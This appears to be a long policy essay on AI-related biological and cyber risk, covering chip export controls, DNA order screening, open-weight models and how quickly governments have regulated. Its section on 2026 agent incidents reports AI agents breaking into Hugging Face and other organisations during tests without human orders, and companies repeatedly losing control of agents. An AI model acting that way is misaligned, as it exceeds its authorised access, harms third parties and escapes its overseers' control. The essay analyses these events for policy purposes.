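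Some biological defences can also use AI. *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to develop medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse. Homeland Security Newswire lists a start-up that says its model can identify engineered pathogens without an internet connection. The same page carries a warning that investigators still aren't fully ready to determine who carried out a biological attack, which weakens deterrence.

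Defenders of ordinary software have a good chance of keeping up with attackers if they get new AI models early and install patches. Biological attacks are harder to carry out than cyberattacks, but defenders respond more slowly once one succeeds. Preventing a biological attack is therefore worth more than preventing most cyberattacks, even if cyberattacks are far more common.

### What the evidence does to the arithmetic

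The evidence shows that AI is increasing the number of people who could carry out a serious cyberattack. It is probably also increasing the number who could make a known biological weapon, though nobody has measured that increase with a current model. There is almost no evidence on how many people try to attack, which the rare-attacker arithmetic also depends on.

The effect of helping novices depends on how often they would succeed without help. Suppose 10,000 experts would always succeed in carrying out an attack, another 100 million people would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, and one person in a million in each group tries each year. The yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1.1 per cent, and making novices five times as successful raises it to about 1.5 per cent. But if novices start out succeeding once in 1,000 attempts, the same improvement raises the chance from about 10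 to 40 per cent. The laboratory trial doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because completing three tasks with supplied materials involves much less than carrying out an attack.

Forecasters expect AI to affect risk less than it affects skill. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. It would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. These estimates are only opinions, and the same forecasters had overestimated what the models would do in the trial.

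AI has made extortion and theft easier, but no cyberattack is known to have killed people on the scale of a pandemic. The evidence on hacking therefore supports Suleyman and Bhaskar's claim that small groups are becoming more powerful, but not their fear of a billion deaths. A biological attack that deadly remains possible but unproven. Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in practical obstacles rests heavily on models that are now out of date.

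The most useful next study would repeat the 2025 trial with current models, make participants join the steps into one process with a harmless virus, and add a group with biology degrees. Each group would need roughly 300 people, about four times as many as before, for the study to have a reasonable chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6 per cent. The first trial cost $1.9 million, much of it in fixed costs, and METR suggests running such trials twice a year.

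The post adds that this schedule suits models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release. For a capable open-weight model, the trial would have to happen before release.

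## Which points of control remain over chips, models and DNA

A test before release is useful only if somebody can still stop the release. To stop it, a government needs a point of control, meaning a scarce input or step through which it can monitor or restrict a technology. In AI, the candidates are chips, the computing power used for training, and the trained model. In biotechnology, the best candidate is synthetic DNA.

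### Chip factories and export controls

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only established manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's most advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. If these companies cooperated, a government could count almost every new AI chip as it left the factory.

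Most finished chips also end up in a small number of large data centres, which are hard to hide. 100,000 chips of the kind companies were buying in 2024 draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is enough to power more than 100,000 American homes.

The United States has used this concentration against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. The US rules on chips have changed often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and then let sales resume that summer. In December Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, which would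 give up some of the US government's control over China's access to advanced chips.

The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, but people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one, according to the report. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature. Copying a known process should be quicker than inventing one, but mass production would still come after the first working chip.

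### Smuggled chips and location checks

Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabeling them with the name of an invented company.

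By Barnett's figures, the number of smuggled chips in the median estimate would be enough to train a frontier model in secret if one buyer collected them all, though smugglers would probably spread them among many customers. Chinese companies can also get computing power without smuggling, by renting chips over the internet in countries such as Malaysia. American rules have mostly covered where chips go, not who uses them remotely.

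A location check would make chip smuggling easier to detect. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret cryptographic key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Beijing couldn't pass for one in Singapore. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in a machine near the server.

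Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to do them. Neither would do much about the chips that smugglers already have, because the owners can keep them off the internet.

Inspectors may know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, while serving customers takes smaller groups of chips that work separately. Inspectors might therefore tell the two apart by the traffic between machines, without reading anything that customers write. But developers increasingly train a model by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good answers, and training looks much like ordinary use while the model is making those attempts.

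### How long a limit on training would last

A limit on training compute works only while training a dangerous model requires a large cluster. Suppose such a model needs 1,000 times as much compute as a small, unmonitored cluster can supply. If better algorithms divide the requirement by *g* every year, small clusters will be able to train the model after log(1,000) ÷ log(*g*) years. The table shows the number of years for this ratio and two others.

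| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 1,000 times | Gap of 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The yearly gain matters more than the size of the gap. Making the gap ten times larger adds about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

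Barnett takes his range of 3 to 60 from researchers who measured different things. The low figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study at the research group Epoch AI looked at how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. The high figure comes from Aaron Scher, who works with Barnett at MIRI. In 2025 he estimated how quickly later developers match a capability that someone has already demonstrated, and how much less compute they need. The tenfold row is a value in between.

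A developer who is catching up has advantages over a pioneer, such as published methods and a stronger model whose answers it can train on. If governments stopped large training runs before anyone had made a dangerous model, nobody would have one to imitate, so the slow rate would probably be the better guide. If a company had already made one and sold access to it, the limit might last less than two years.

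Other changes could shorten these times. If developers could spread one training run across ten permitted clusters, a gap of 1,000 would shrink to 100, and the threefold case would fall from 6.3 years to 4.2. Barnett suggests making this harder by capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters. Faster chips would also shorten the times if the rules limited the number of chips rather than their computing power. A model trained below the limit might also become dangerous if someone runs it for much longer on each problem. Barnett is a little less worried about that, because if it takes a lot of compute, it would be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

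Limits on research could make these times much longer. If they held the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, a thousandfold gap would last 17 years. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require some such limits. He sees an advantage in the small number of people who can advance the frontier, because a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might struggle to hide their disappearance.

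### Models that anyone can copy

Once a model exists, a government has to control the file that contains its weights. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and about a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove their copies, but it couldn't delete the ones on people's own computers.

Developers can't keep safeguards in place on an open model, but they can control what it learns before publication. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models did as well as before on unrelated tests and resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request. Filtering training data is a promising way to make open models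 safer, but it depends on developers choosing to do it, and nobody can apply it to a model that has already been released.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December, and Mallaby's 2026 figure for China was eight months. Open models may be further behind in practice than on tests, because developers can train models to do well on well-known tests.

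The gap seems wider in hacking. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's open-weight models with leading American ones and found the largest differences in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more. This difference in success rates doesn't convert easily into a gap in months, though.

The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles in a little over four months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader could handle tasks about 60 per cent as long, and one eight months behind could handle tasks about a quarter as long. Three to eight months is too short for a hospital to replace an old computer system, and Toner's adaptation buffer is shorter still for defenders who learn about a capability only when a company announces it.

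Hardware adds less delay than one might expect. The largest open models need a server with several expensive chips, but a criminal can rent such a server for tens of dollars an hour. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, which would stop some people from renting.

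### How companies screen DNA orders

A DNA company knows who each customer is and what they order. Most companies that screen use software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Jason Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when the software finds a match, his company and others like it look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

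The most detailed case for controlling synthetic DNA is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the charity Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They and their research partners considered more than 200 other things a government might control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. People can improvise many laboratory supplies at home, but almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length pieces of it. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union.

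Screening isn't expensive. Free software can check the sequences, and IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. But a company that screens bears costs and delays that a competitor that doesn't screen avoids, and it gains little from preventing an attack that might never have happened. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

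Tests of the system have been discouraging. A 2025 study suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other researchers disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies, including one that IFP authors worked on, support the general finding. Some companies that claimed to screen did it badly. A study in *Science* found that AI tools from around 2023 could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. The software's developers have since improved it. Some harmless proteins redesigned in the same way no longer worked reliably, so an attacker who fooled the software might have ended up with a useless protein.

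### What partial screening can achieve

IFP's goal for 2030 is that more than 80 per cent of companies screen their orders and customers, and that 90 per cent recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screen, those companies catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and an attacker picks a company at random, the chance of a refusal is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If refusals had no other consequences, the attacker could keep trying and would have an 81 per cent chance of success within five orders. If half of all refusals ended the plot, because police arrested the attacker or the attacker gave up, the chance of ever succeeding would be 44 per cent.

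Reporting suspicious orders is therefore about as important as refusing them. But even if the police stopped everyone whose order was refused, there would still be a 28 per cent chance that the first order goes through. To reduce the risk further, screening has to deter people from ordering at all.

IFP thinks screening DNA orders can deter attackers even if only some companies do it, and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. The comparison is a little too encouraging. A professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while an attacker may need only a few successful orders and may care less about prison. In IFP's own, more detailed model,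 raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly only above 50 or 60 per cent.

Even if screening met IFP's target, it would fall far short of the 99 per cent that can be needed against rare attackers, so it can only be one barrier among several.

### Who has to screen

American screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. In April 2024 the White House tied screening to research funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department, scientists with federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic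 DNA only from companies that followed the framework, though the companies only had to declare that they did.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises NSTM-6, the stricter policy that replaced the framework on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and the suppliers. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

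The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening, and a lone attacker would look for such a supplier. Certification could also make these suppliers easier to find, because scientists need to know which suppliers have certificates. Before the policy came out, IFP warned that attackers could use a public list of companies that screen to learn which ones to avoid.

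A law that covered every supplier would solve both problems. Cotton introduced one in the Senate in January 2026, and The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says it would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar bill in the House. The idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make DNA, among the signers of an open letter for it.

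The European Union had no law on these purchases in June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission has complained that national rules on screening differ or don't exist, and its proposed Biotech Act would create a common framework. But Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that the main regulation had not entered full negotiations by the summer. An Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the proposal on 7 October (*EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, OTS 2026).

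Britain issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2024 and has since made compulsory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate that every £1 Britain spent on compulsory screening would save £3.50 in expected losses from pandemics. China has a general biosecurity law, and its leading DNA companies have taken significant steps on their own. According to IFP, no government had a screening mandate in effect as of June 2026.

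American rules may reach some foreign companies. At least one German supplier adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. This would work best on companies that want American customers, but China's home market is large enough that some companies don't need them.

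### Benchtop machines and short fragments

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there may be no order for a company to check. Few laboratories have one, and current machines can make only fairly short pieces, but the machines are becoming more common and the pieces longer. American rules used to do little to control them. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes federal guidance from 2023 that only recommended measures such as restricting access and keeping records of what a machine had printed.

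NSTM-6 is much stricter. A machine bought with federal funding must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. IFP says cryptography makes screening possible even on machines with no internet connection, and that building this in now would be far easier than modifying thousands of machines later. Private buyers can still get machines without these controls.

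Short DNA fragments are harder to control than gene-length DNA. Up to five times as many companies make them, and it is often hard to tell what a fragment is for. IFP reports that some software can screen fragments of 30 units with few false alarms, but no single company can see what a customer has bought elsewhere. Suppliers have started building a shared system to compare orders.

Sentinel Bio became more cautious during 2026 about how long screening will last. Five months after the IFP guide came out, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of joining short fragments had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents might make many current screening procedures inadequate without further repairs. They are still optimistic, but say screening may become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they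 would put less effort into it. This admission deserves some weight because their charity pays for much of this work.

They have already begun to look for other points of control, including collections of live pathogens and laboratories that do experiments for paying customers. Someone who obtains a live pathogen doesn't need to build one from DNA, so a government would achieve little by screening every DNA order if it left the collections poorly guarded.

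### Which control is firmer

Governments have a firmer point of control over AI than over biotechnology, as long as nobody has trained a dangerous model. A few factories make the chips, a few hundred large buildings could hold most of them, and neither fact is likely to change much before 2030. Biology has no comparable bottleneck, and even a perfect American law would not directly reach most DNA companies. But controlling chips will stop being useful before chipmaking stops being concentrated, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. On the estimates above, a limit on training might work for two to six years.

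Once someone publishes or steals an AI model, governments have firmer control over biology than over AI. They have only months to act before the model spreads, whereas every new biological attacker still has to obtain physical material. A DNA company that misses one dangerous order can still stop the next, although with a contagious virus, one missed order might be enough for an attack. Nobody has measured how quickly screening is becoming less effective, so there is no table like the one for compute. The outcome depends partly on whether governments secure benchtop DNA synthesis machines while there are still few of them.

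The two controls are therefore most useful in sequence. If early testing or limits on chips delayed a model that could guide a novice through making a virus, governments could use the time to make every DNA supplier screen its orders. The model would then be less dangerous when it spread. Hackers need no material that a company could refuse to sell them, so governments have no similar second control over cyberattacks.

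## How fast governments have acted

A limit on AI training that would work for two to six years is useful only if governments can agree on it in less time than that. Since 1946, their attempts to control dangerous technologies have taken from sixteen months to almost 25 years. By December 2026, their shorter record on AI included a major European law, a few American state laws, and the official response to a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations.

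### Four earlier attempts

The United States first tested a nuclear bomb in July 1945. Eleven months later, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its own veto. The plan had failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

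Slower efforts did better, including the one to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. There were four at the time, and there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, is part of the reason. Countries without the weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for help with nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament. It also helped that enriching uranium is hard and that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for their own bombs, and it pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end their programmes. Although the treaty took effect nearly 25 years after the first nuclear test, only five countries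 had tested a bomb by then.

Biologists acted much faster on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines sixteen months later, in June 1976. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet.

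The NIH guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference applied only to research at institutions that received NIH funding. Congress debated a law to cover everyone else but never passed one. Fifty years later, American rules on buying synthetic DNA have a similar gap. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years because the experiments seemed safer than people had feared. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause quickly, but it gives little reason to think such rules would stop someone who wanted to do harm, partly because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

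Governments also agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military value, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It made germ warfare disreputable, but without inspections it couldn't stop the secret Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

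The American attempt to restrict encryption failed almost completely. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls while the government held a copy of every key. Few people bought the chip, and a researcher found a way around it within about a year. Export limits on strong encryption lasted longer, but software companies complained that foreign rivals were selling better products. The administration dropped most of the limits in January 2000, when anyone with a computer had already been able to get strong encryption for years.

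### How far the cases can guide anyone

Control lasted where someone held something everyone else needed, such as enriched uranium or grant money, and where the people who had to show restraint were few and mostly willing. It failed for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose signatories could not check on each other, and for encryption, whose users needed nothing that the US government held. The same technology can therefore resemble the successes at one stage and the failures at the next, as AI does before and after a developer publishes a model's weights.

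Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are easy to pick to suit a conclusion. Someone writing in 1950 would have listed nuclear weapons as a failure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares today's AI races with the nuclear arms race and the trade in banned narcotics around 1960. Readers who think mainly of nuclear treaties will feel more hopeful than those who think of heroin. All four cases also involve an attempt to control the technology, so they leave out the many inventions that governments ignored.

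Kennedy's numbers also warrant some caution, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress the worst case. Nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without a treaty. Luck also played a part, and the whole record would look different if nuclear war had broken out in October 1962.

Governments often moved fastest after a crisis. Within ten months of the end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the superpowers had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Ferguson mentions a similar case in American industry. Within nine months of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the nuclear industry had set up a body that inspects its members' plants. Every American nuclear utility joined.

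### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, so software for choosing job applicants would face more rules than a spam filter. It barely covered general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed it. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. But the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also change the computing threshold that defines the most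 powerful models without a new law, which is a sensible way to help the rules keep pace with the technology.

The main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin on the same day. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so the postponement took eight months, compared with 39 months to pass the Act.

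The delay was partly practical, because standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies needed to be sure how to comply. But companies had also lobbied for relief, and European leaders worried about falling behind America. Starting in December 2026, the same amendment bans some uses of AI to make sexual images, so legislators could still add rules quickly when they agreed on them.

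### Britain, China and the channel between the great powers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The institute's tests of frontier models give Britain unusually good information about them, but the institute can't block a model, and Britain has almost no special legal power to act on what it learns. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one.

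China has been faster. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had final ones in force by 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The regulators didn't need an elected parliament's approval. Rules for AI that imitates a human companion took effect in July 2026, as the South China Morning Post reported that month in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. However, most of the 2023 rules concern what chatbots tell the public and which services must register. The requirement that chatbots respect "core socialist values", for example, does little to reduce the risk that a model could help someone make a virus.

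American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. A channel could prevent a misunderstanding if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks, much as the US-Soviet hotline was meant to do in 1963, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

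### American orders and state laws

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, President Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Presidents can issue such orders, and revoke those of their predecessors, without approval from Congress.

Trump's order on testing followed Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back its Mythos model. Andrea Miotti, writing in Persuasion, quotes the head of the National Security Agency saying the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Ferguson reports that Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it after David Sacks objected. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some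 companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency best placed to test models, has a budget of about $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a leading company can earn. He also notes that in March the White House asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI.

Congress has so far resisted the administration's wish to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on such laws from a budget bill. State legislators introduced about 370 AI measures in the first part of 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers, according to Financial Times figures that Ferguson cites. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it.

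In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safeguards in place before they started training a large model, and to be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches* attributes the veto to his fear of holding the technology back. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill singled out expensive models whether or not their uses were risky. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026.

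### The agent incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was an unplanned test of how fast governments respond. It took place between 11 and 13 July, during an internal OpenAI test, and no person had ordered it (Common Dreams, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It published the report on 26 August, the same day outside investigators published theirs.

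Other companies had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Meta later reported an incident too. So the public learned about one very visible attack within days, but about others only after months.

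The public may still not know about every case in which AI companies lost control of their agents. California sued OpenAI in November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it is sharing information with the state. No court has yet tested either account.

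Voluntary measures came first. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. At the end of that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, that leaves later regulation possible.

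Binding measures have mostly remained proposals. Soon after the attack, a Democrat and a Republican in the House worked on an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems and would let federal officials step in if a system was causing harm. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that the Senate blocked a similar bill in September, although a Republican, John Kennedy, had introduced it. Bill Gates thinks the idea shows how little the people discussing it know about the technology, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being switched off. He would rather make monitoring compulsory.

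California acted sooner than Congress. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites the agent incidents and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order also sped up two new laws on the private auditors who check AI models.

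A panel of four experts delivered its recommendations on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would let officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and would cut the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that California could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. All of these measures need new legislation. Two weeks later, Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Newsom was planning an order that would let agencies prepare to carry out such laws before the legislature passed them.

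None of these steps had imposed a new binding safety duty on frontier developers by early December, almost five months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The lawsuit relies on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### The delays in months and doublings

The table gives some of these delays in calendar time and in doublings of the length of task that AI can handle. The number of doublings is based on an assumed doubling time of seven months until the end of 2023 and four months since. These are round figures based on estimates by METR and the AI Security Institute.

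| From | To | Binding on developers? | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | China's rules on generative AI, August 2023 | Yes | 8.5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | Yes | 32 | 7 |
| ChatGPT | California's SB 53 in force, January 2026 | Yes | 37 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | EU power to enforce its duties, August 2026 | Yes | 44 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | Federal safety law for frontier AI | None by December 2026 | over 48 | over 10 |
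| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Newsom's order, September 2026 | No | 24 | 6 |
| Mythos held back, April 2026 | Federal testing order, June 2026 | No | about 2 | half |
| Hugging Face disclosure, July 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | No | 2.5 | half |

If task length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, as METR's faster estimate has it, then twelve or thirteen doublings passed before the EU could enforce its rules, instead of ten. Counting from ChatGPT's release is also arbitrary, since the EU had begun work before then. And the number of doublings doesn't measure how outdated a law has become. A duty to report serious incidents works as well for a model that can do day-long tasks as for one limited to minute-long tasks, while a rule based on a list of dangerous abilities could soon need rewriting.

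The clearest pattern in the table is that governments adopted voluntary measures faster than binding ones. A government can write an order or negotiate an accord within the three to eight months by which open-weight models trail, but no law in the table came into force that quickly. Even the Chinese rules took slightly longer. An American agency that wants to use an adaptation buffer will therefore have to rely on powers it already holds when the buffer begins.

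### Slow or unwilling

A government that acts late may be unable to move faster, or it may not want to. One way to tell is to see how long it takes to do something it wants to do. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in less than seven months. Most of the delay since then is due to Governor Newsom's veto, and he may have had good reasons for it. The long European negotiation over the AI Act is a better example of real slowness, because most of the participants wanted some kind of law.

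Chip controls show both problems. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule to address this loophole until 16 November 2026, 49 months after the first export controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the meantime, the department approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. Since it could process those approvals, it could probably have closed the loophole sooner.

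Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Wiblin, who argues for slowing AI down, cites figures showing that 67 per cent think it is developing too fast and 2 per cent too slowly. He adds that four in five people, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. A Reuters poll in October found that most voters thought neither Trump nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

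Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. Another group ran an advertising campaign for a federal ban on state AI laws, but it failed, partly because Steve Bannon opposed it. Local protesters have had more direct success than most legislators, blocking or delaying at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025.

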